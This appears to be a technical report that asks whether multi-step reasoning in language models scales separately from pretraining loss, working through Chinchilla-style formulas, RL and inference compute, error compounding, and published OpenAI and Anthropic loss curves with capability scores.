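# Does multi-step reasoning follow its own scaling law once pretraining levels off?

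## The claim, its rivals and what each predicts

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it to do tasks. Between early 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's first-stage models hardly improved at predicting text, while its finished products improved steeply in mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. One explanation is that multi-step reasoning has its own scaling law (a regular relation between the resources a developer puts in and the resulting performance), which depends on different resources from the scaling law for text prediction.

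In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures behind the puzzle in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He credits pretraining with most of OpenAI's progress over those years and says later training mainly draws out abilities a model already has. The blogger thezvi soon concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the progress came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

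### Pretraining and its law

The first stage is pretraining. A developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of text, the training program changes them slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result, before any further training, is called the base model.

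Pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts. Take a text of n tokens that the model has not seen, note the probability p that it gave to each correct token, and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. At a probability of one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39, so lower is better. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity. Losses can't be compared directly if they were measured on different texts, or on models that split text into tokens differently. For instance, OpenAI measured its series on its internal code, so a loss of 0.9 there doesn't show that a model is better than one with a loss of 1.9 on web text.

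Researchers measure compute, the input resource, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOP. For each parameter and token, making the prediction takes two operations and calculating the correction takes four.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

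L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of compute takes a model below it. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens, D. Each penalty follows a power law, shrinking as N or D grows.

The constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Rounding had distorted one exponent, and the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own showcase model, Chinchilla, on 20. The corrected formula agrees with the 20:

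L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which makes the second term (parameters) 0.0815 and the third (data) 0.0752, for a loss of 1.9739. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens multiplies the compute by 100. It also divides the parameter term by 10^0.3478, or 2.23, and the data term by 10^0.3658, or 2.32. Another hundredfold increase in compute, split the same way, divides each term by the same factor again.

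| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9739 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.8862 | 0.0877 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.8476 | 0.0386 |

The second hundredfold increase takes a hundred times as much compute as the first and lowers the loss by less than half as much, but each removes about 56 per cent of the remaining distance to the floor. Halving that distance takes roughly fifty times the compute from any starting point. The law therefore predicts diminishing returns from the beginning, and a developer who sees them has no reason yet to think that it has failed.

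The lower rows of the table are extrapolated far beyond the range of the models used in the fit, so their values are less certain than the decimals suggest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The same caution applies to any curve fitted to reasoning scores, which usually have fewer data points.

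### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. When developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train reasoning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, the program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Developers need a way to recognise correct solutions, but they don't have to supply worked solutions. They can increase the compute by adding tasks, allowing more attempts at each task or allowing longer attempts.

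A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. RL with checkable rewards reinforces the kinds of steps that tend to end in a correct answer. In practice, these include splitting a problem up, checking a result and starting again. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

Longer chains of thought use more inference compute, which is the compute needed to run the model after training. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of Chinchilla's size uses around 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 100-token answer and a hundred times as much for a 10,000-token chain of thought, ignoring the extra compute needed to attend to a longer text. Generating many answers and picking one increases inference compute in the same way.

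Neither RL nor a longer chain of thought changes the pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the RL stage. Pachocki concedes that chain of thought leaves perplexity unchanged but still raises capabilities drastically. Scores can therefore rise while the loss stays flat. The open question is how far they can rise this way and what sets the limit.

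This report refers repeatedly to two measures of the rise. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Both measures work less well at the top of their range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's own evaluations that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

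### How the question arose

During 2024 the leading companies kept releasing small and mid-sized models that matched or beat their earlier large ones, but they did not release large successors. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for that year, then removed the date from its website. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Two months later Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a newsletter article from that December, collects these claims, including that OpenAI's Orion improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

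The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Sonnet. Anthropic's prices make that plausible, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both sides relied on unnamed sources, and neither presented a loss curve.

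In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to train on. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts that he later described 2020 to 2025 as "the age of scaling" and said the field was returning to research. In December 2026 OpenAI wrote in *The demand for frontier intelligence* that reasoning models had been at the core of capability improvements for two years.

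### Four things called a plateau

Much of the argument since then has run together four quantities, each of which can level off without the others.

The amount of compute used in pretraining depends on what labs budget for it. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed some 10²⁷ FLOP to keep to that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons. The first is that chips were scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need 200,000 or more for months. The second is that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Anthropic also trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according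 to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

The loss a base model reaches can be higher or lower than its training budget alone would suggest. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took nearly as much compute as Chinchilla, yet the corrected formula gives it a loss of 2.00 against Chinchilla's 1.97, because its developers made it too large and trained it on too little data. A company may also accept a higher loss on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers instead train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run, and long chains of thought make that choice more attractive.

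Benchmark scores level off even when models keep improving, because a test has a maximum score. As Pachocki notes, the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely exhausted by the time of GPT-4, so they were no longer useful for measuring further progress.

The last quantity is the return on each further unit of compute, which the pretraining law describes. This return declines continuously, as the table above shows. If the law broke down, a new, larger model's loss would lie clearly above the fitted curve. Flat loss during years of flat pretraining budgets is not evidence of a breakdown. A disappointing product isn't either, because loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on actual language tasks, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes.

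When this report speaks of a plateau without further comment, it means the second of these quantities, the pretraining loss.

### The four hypotheses

S is a model's score on reasoning tasks, L is the pretraining loss of its base model, R is the compute used for RL, and T is inference compute. The rival explanations differ in how S depends on L, R and T.

Under the single law, S = f(L), reasoning follows from pretraining progress. It only appears to start late because f is nearly flat at high loss and steep at low loss. Pachocki's article contains a version of this idea. He expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as a model nears the unknown floor. But however steep f is, S can't improve under this law unless L changes.

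The one-time step hypothesis adds a constant to the score: S = f(L) + s. A base model has been trained on many worked solutions and can imitate them, but unreliably. RL teaches it to reason in writing whenever that helps, which raises the score by s, and further RL adds little. On this view, the industry got this gain in 2024 and 2025 and cannot get it again.

The strong form of the claim that reasoning has its own scaling law is the separate curve, S = f(L) + g(R, T), where g keeps rising with RL compute (R) or inference compute (T) while the base model stays the same. If this is right, a developer could stop improving base models and still make progress by increasing R and T.

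Scores also rise with RL compute on the dependent curve, but the base model sets the rate of the rise or its asymptote, the level that the curve approaches as R grows without limit. The score is then no longer a sum of two separate parts, so it has to be written as S = h(R, T; L). Pachocki's history of his own company's models fits this reading rather well. He writes that GPT-4 was the model that could use chain of thought productively, and that this motivated the training that led to reasoning models. If he is right, the same RL on a much weaker base would have achieved less.

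One of the tests uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 tries. When k is large, pass@k therefore includes many problems that a base model solves only occasionally. If RL only turns occasional successes into regular ones, the base model's pass@k should catch up with the reasoning model's as k grows.

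| | Single law | One-time step | Separate curve | Dependent curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at constant pretraining loss | Flat | One jump when RL arrives, then flat | Keep rising with RL or inference compute | Keep rising, by an amount that differs between base models |
| Shape of the curve against RL compute | No lasting rise | Steep at first, with an early ceiling | Long rise, with the same shape on every base model | Long rise, with a slope or asymptote that differs between base models |
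| Pass@k at large k | Base model equals reasoning model | Base model catches up | Reasoning model stays ahead, and more RL widens the lead | Reasoning model can lead, by more on a stronger base |
| Effect of a better base model | Accounts for the whole gain | Raises scores before and after the jump about equally | Raises the starting point only | Raises the slope or the asymptote |
| Progress after RL compute stops growing quickly | Continues at the pace of pretraining | Has already fallen back to the pace of pretraining | Slows, unless inference compute or better RL methods make up for it | Slows until a better base model lifts the curve |

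Some of these predictions distinguish the hypotheses better than others. A step and a curve look alike over a small range of RL compute, so telling them apart requires runs whose compute differs by large factors. Pass@k is the least decisive of the five, since RL could keep making rare successes more reliable for a long time, with great practical effect, without the model ever solving a problem that the base model could not have solved by luck. The clearest test is between the separate and the dependent curve, and it involves giving two base models of different quality the same RL and comparing their gains. Different hypotheses may also hold for different tasks, so school mathematics could show a step while long programming projects show a curve.

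### Laws in compute and trends in time

Most of the evidence people cite for a separate reasoning scaling law is a chart of performance over time. A scaling law relates performance to an input, such as compute, and a trend over time does not imply that relationship.

Suppose that a reasoning score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, and that RL compute grows by g tenfold steps a year. The score then rises linearly over time, by b × g points a year. A gain of ten points a year is not enough to determine b. The gain could come from ten points per tenfold step with one step a year, or from five points per step with two steps a year. b could even be zero, if better pretraining data produced the entire gain. If the growth of RL compute slowed to a factor of three a year, the score would rise by 4.8 points a year in the first case, 2.4 in the second and still ten in the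 third.

Between 2023 and 2026 developers changed their data, their training methods, the length of the chains of thought and the tools that models could use, often in the same release. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Thezvi accepts the account but asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving over time. We cannot answer that from results tracked over time. We need an experiment that fixes the base model, varies the RL compute over a wide range and measures the scores, then repeats the process with a better base.

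## Ruling out a late rise that pretraining alone would produce

A score on long tasks can stay near zero for years and then climb steeply, even if the underlying skill improves steadily. If that happened between 2023 and 2025, a single scaling law is enough to explain the rise. Testing this explanation requires only base models and a different way of scoring them.

### How steady progress becomes a late rise

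Suppose that a task takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent of one another, and that a single error ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability pⁿ. To find the length it completes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln 0.5, or

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
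|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

The score on a 100-step test stays near zero as accuracy per step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, then jumps from 13 to 90 per cent as accuracy per step rises from 98 to 99.9 per cent. When accuracy per step is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that number.

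*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this formula. If the error rate per step halves every period, task length doubles. Accuracy per step then rises from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 per cent, so progress seems to be running out when it is measured with short questions.

The formula accounts for the shape of the rise, but not for what raises p. Under the single law, only a lower pretraining loss can do that, and the fall in loss might be too small to notice. If each step is a single token, −ln p is the loss on that token. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy lowers it by 0.009. If one token in a hundred is such a step, the average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.00009, yet the model now completes tasks ten times as long. A loss curve that looks flat is therefore not enough alone to refute the single law.

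A bigger difficulty is that loss falls slowly as pretraining compute grows. If errors per step shrink in proportion to the gap between the loss and its floor, each doubling of task length takes roughly fifty times the compute on the corrected Chinchilla formula. Sinha and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months for METR's time horizon, and no developer increases its pretraining compute fiftyfold every seven months. A single law can fit this trend only if errors on reasoning steps fall much faster than the average loss, perhaps because developers train on better mathematics and code. Measuring p directly on base models would show whether they do.

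### Errors that lead to more errors

The derivation assumes that p stays the same throughout a task. To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion on 100 sequences each, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

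With one word per turn, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half its sequences within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, half the sequences would contain a mistake only after about 69 turns. Reaching that point in 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent. Larger models went much longer than smaller ones before making a mistake, although the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law with at most four sizes per family.

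Accuracy fell over successive turns, which could have been caused by the longer text or by the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, largely avoided this drop. But the more errors the history contained, the worse even these large models all did at turn 100. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation follows a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

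Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which RL has trained to reason before answering, did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason, according to Sinha and colleagues, is that RL rewards success at the task over plausible continuation. Another is that the setup removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Hiding older turns from an ordinary model also reduced self-conditioning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

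A further test required models to do the whole sum in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete even four steps, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80 per cent accuracy, which would mean about one error in 10,000 steps if errors were independent. The gain from V3 to R1 is hard to explain with a single law, because it came without a new round of pretraining. But it doesn't establish a second curve, since ordinary models also did much better when the researchers let them write out their steps, and two points can't distinguish a curve from a one-time gain. The task is also artificial, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

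Errors also cluster in records of agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

When errors cluster, pⁿ can underestimate the share of flawless runs as well as overestimate it. If those software figures held throughout a run, the error rate would settle at about 4.8 per cent of steps. At that rate, half the runs would still be flawless after 14 steps if errors were independent, but after about 23 if they clustered, because a few bad runs would contain many of the mistakes.

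These records don't prove that one error causes the next. Harder tasks may produce more errors both before and after any given point, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small positive correlation between step errors in only one of four conditions, the one where the steps of a reasoning chain shared a context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law.

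The length of task a model can complete depends on more than p. A model that stops copying its own mistakes, or that detects and corrects them, can complete longer tasks with the same accuracy on a fresh step. Neither improvement requires a lower pretraining loss, so a rise in task length beyond what pⁿ predicts suggests a mechanism other than the one in the table.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

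Researchers argued about late, sudden gains well before reasoning models existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that researchers could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) instead attributes the jumps to the researchers' choice of metric. If a test of adding large numbers gives a point only when all five digits of an answer are right, a model with 50 per cent accuracy per digit scores about 3 per cent, one with 70 per cent scores 17, and one with 90 per cent scores 59. The score is again pⁿ, with digits as the steps. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers used metrics that gave credit for partly correct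 answers, they found that models got more of the digits right as they grew, without a sudden jump. Other scientists told the magazine that this did not rule out emergence altogether.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 datasets at regular intervals during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On each dataset, models with the same loss had nearly the same score, whatever their size.

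On eight datasets, scores improved from the outset as loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Du and colleagues write the pattern as

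score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where 0 stands for guessing, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. This is the single law with a late start built in. OpenAI's account of abilities that appeared at particular losses, which the next section examines, has the same form.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the threshold would disappear under continuous metrics. They measured the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options. The threshold remained under both metrics. At losses above 2.2, the Brier score improved a little, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options an equal chance.

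This is good evidence that some late starts are more than a scoring effect, but it covers MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple choice. For GSM8K, the only multi-step problems among the four, Du and colleagues used exact match, the all-or-nothing metric that Schaeffer and colleagues had objected to. The dispute therefore remained open for multi-step problems, which matter most here. The value of 2.2 also holds only for Du and colleagues' own tokeniser and mixture of text.

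Later work found other real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever metric is used. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) covers models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at times that varied with the starting point, even though the training loss fell smoothly. Because these jumps happen during pretraining, they can't explain why a model improves after pretraining has finished.

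### How well loss predicts scores

If the single law held in practice, loss would be a good guide to reasoning scores. The results are mixed. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves predictable from smaller models. Simple benchmarks also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. But Ruan's predictor is a small set of underlying capabilities that model families reach with different amounts of compute. Its success shows that abilities rise together in an orderly way, but the rise could have more than one cause.

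Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how pretraining loss relates to task scores. They found a close linear fit, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to one cause, citing a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across model sizes, architectures and even tokenisers, provided that the pretraining data stay the same.

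That condition rarely holds between one commercial model and the next. Two base models from the same company can have equal losses but different reasoning scores because the company changed the data, with no RL involved. The strict form of the single law, S = f(L), would then fail even though the gain came from pretraining.

### A scaling law with a bend

A late rise could also be a bend in the old law. An ordinary power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, once the floor is subtracted, so it has no place for a slow start. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many real scaling curves begin flat, near their initial level, and only gradually start to follow a power law. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With a single bend it reads

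y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or loss, x is the input, such as compute, and a is the floor. When x is well below d, the last bracket is close to 1, and y − a falls with exponent c₀. When x is well above d, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁ and the curve falls faster if c₁ is positive. The constant d sets where the curve bends, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Each further bend adds another bracket with its own constants.

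Suppose that c₀ = 0.05, c₁ = 0.25 and f = 0.2, and compare a bend at 10²⁴ FLOP with one at 10²⁶. At 10²³ FLOP, the two curves differ by less than one part in a million of the distance to the floor, which no experiment could detect. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the curve with the earlier bend is 44 per cent closer to the floor than the other. Data from before a sharp bend therefore contain practically no information about where it lies, or whether there is one. A gradual bend is easier to detect early. With f = 1, the curve lies about 2 per cent below the straight line at a tenth of d, and a careful set of runs might detect that difference.

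Caballero and colleagues report accurate extrapolations with their formula, but they acknowledge that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve of one variable. A good fit to past reasoning scores is therefore weak evidence that pretraining compute caused the bend. RL starting at d could have produced the same curve.

Some formulas with more than one power law cannot produce a late acceleration. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits pretraining loss with L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f), where C is compute. When b and e are positive, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster and the other comes to dominate, so the curve can only become shallower on logarithmic axes. Bends do occur in ordinary pretraining, but a bend of this type makes loss fall more slowly than a single power law extrapolated from lower compute would predict.

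### Whether reasoning has its own exponent within pretraining

The analysis so far uses a pretraining loss averaged over very different kinds of text. If the loss on reasoning fell with a larger exponent than the rest, it could keep improving while the average barely moved. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, came close to testing this. They compared questions about facts with programming tasks, using code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget, they varied the split between parameters and training tokens to find the best one for each skill, measured by the loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets.

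Knowledge did best with more parameters, and code with more data. Part of the difference came from the training mix, which was about 58 per cent factual text and 20 per cent code. The researchers varied these shares at the smallest budget, and knowledge still needed more parameters than code when both had the same share. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

Roberts and colleagues found a difference in the best way to spend a budget, but this doesn't show a difference in how fast the loss falls as the budget grows. They tried the two-term power law on the skill tests, but it fitted poorly, so they drew a separate parabola for each budget. Their study therefore offers no exponent to compare with the one for ordinary text. Their largest budget was also about 200 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and they acknowledge that other forms of reasoning may behave differently from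 code.

The study does expose a weakness in any argument that relies on a flat loss. At the smallest budget, raising the share of code in the mix lowered the loss on code by more than moving up to the next budget did with the original mix, while the loss on general web text rose. A developer could therefore improve programming with the same compute, and the loss on a badly chosen validation text would show no progress. This objection applies less to OpenAI's series because the company measured loss on code, though that does little to answer it for mathematics.

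Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a stranger pattern in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, when they trained small models from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "A is B's father" and "B is C's father". The models had to choose, from ten options, a fact that was missing from the graph but followed from others, such as "A is C's grandfather". One graph, with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts, came from a real database, and they generated the rest from logical rules. They mostly replaced names with random numbers so that the models couldn't infer answers from the wording.

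As models got larger, their loss on the training facts fell steadily, but after long training their loss on the inferred facts fell and then rose again, tracing a U. Wang and colleagues attribute the U to overfitting, in which the larger models memorised the training facts at the expense of the rules. If they are right, the U isn't evidence of a separate law under which reasoning gets worse with scale. At their batch size of 1,024, a run of 10,000 steps would go through the real graph about 33 times, far more repetition than most text gets in ordinary pretraining. If training stops at the right time, a larger model can match the minimum loss on the inferred facts.

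The relation that did hold was that the smallest model able to reach that optimum needed about 124 more parameters for each additional bit of graph search entropy, a measure of how much there is to learn by moving through the graph. The models wrote no intermediate steps and had no RL, so this relation describes the capacity needed for silent inference and gives no reason to expect a late rise in long, written reasoning.

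### Running the check

The check starts with a family of base models, or checkpoints from one training run, that use the same training data and tokeniser. Otherwise a change in the data could be mistaken for a change in the scaling law. For each model we need the pretraining loss on a fixed text and the model's answers to a set of multi-step problems.

The next job is to rescore those problems with partial credit. For problems that come with a worked solution, one can use the bits per byte of that solution:

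−(1/B) Σ log₂ pᵢ

where B is the solution's length in bytes and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each correct token. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) applies this measure to GSM8K and to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, because small and medium-sized models score close to chance on them. On the new measure, runs of every size and with every strategy for stretching the training data fell on a single curve against validation loss. That is the smooth result which the exact-match scores in Du and colleagues' study could not have revealed.

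Bits per byte is a better measure for base models than for reasoning models, which may solve a problem differently from the worked solution. Accuracy per step is fairer for comparing the two. As in the running-total task, a checker marks a step correct if it follows from the state before it, even if that state was wrong.

If accuracy per step improves smoothly as pretraining loss falls, even while full-task scores sit near zero, the late rise is a product of task length and scoring. If accuracy per step stays flat and then turns upwards at some loss, there is a real threshold, but pretraining still produces it. A further test is to predict the full-task score as pⁿ, where p is accuracy per step and n is the number of steps. A base model whose accuracy per step goes from 98 to 99 per cent should go from about 13 to 37 per cent on 100-step tasks. If it reaches 70 per cent instead, the steps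 are not independent, or the model has learned to recover from errors.

The last step is to place the reasoning models on the same chart, each at the loss of its own base model. If the single law holds, they will lie on the base models' curve. Points well above the curve show that RL or longer thinking has added something, but not whether the addition will keep growing.

Even if base models follow a smooth curve, there could still be a second source of progress, because all four hypotheses allow pretraining to raise scores. The curve would show only that pretraining can produce a late rise, and how much it contributed depends on how far the loss fell. The check also cannot rule out a bend beyond the largest model in the family, or an improvement on kinds of text missing from the validation set.

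## Checking whether pretraining levelled off, and what rose meanwhile

How much pretraining contributed to the rise in reasoning depends on how far the loss fell, which the leading companies did not disclose until late 2026. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses, from the first Claude to three unreleased models. He also paired the losses of both companies' models with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these numbers, we can compare models with the same loss.

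### The two loss curves

OpenAI tested its base models on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki chose this test because his company relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He gives rounded losses for the models he discusses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, takes more exact values and the AECI scores from Kaplan's charts. The fourth column of the table converts each loss L into e^(−L), the probability a model would have to give every correct token to produce that loss.

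| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | Equivalent probability | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
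| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | |

In the two years between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by about 0.008. GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, was still close to GPT-4, and thezvi dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 is the only model from those years with a clearly lower loss than the rest.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The first slope overstates how quickly the loss fell after GPT-4, because it includes the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was about ten times the drop from GPT-4 to o3. At the 2026 pace, the drop from GPT-4 to o3 would have taken OpenAI less than three weeks.

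Anthropic's series has a different shape. These are the values that 机器之心 reports:

| Anthropic model | Date on the chart | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
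| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
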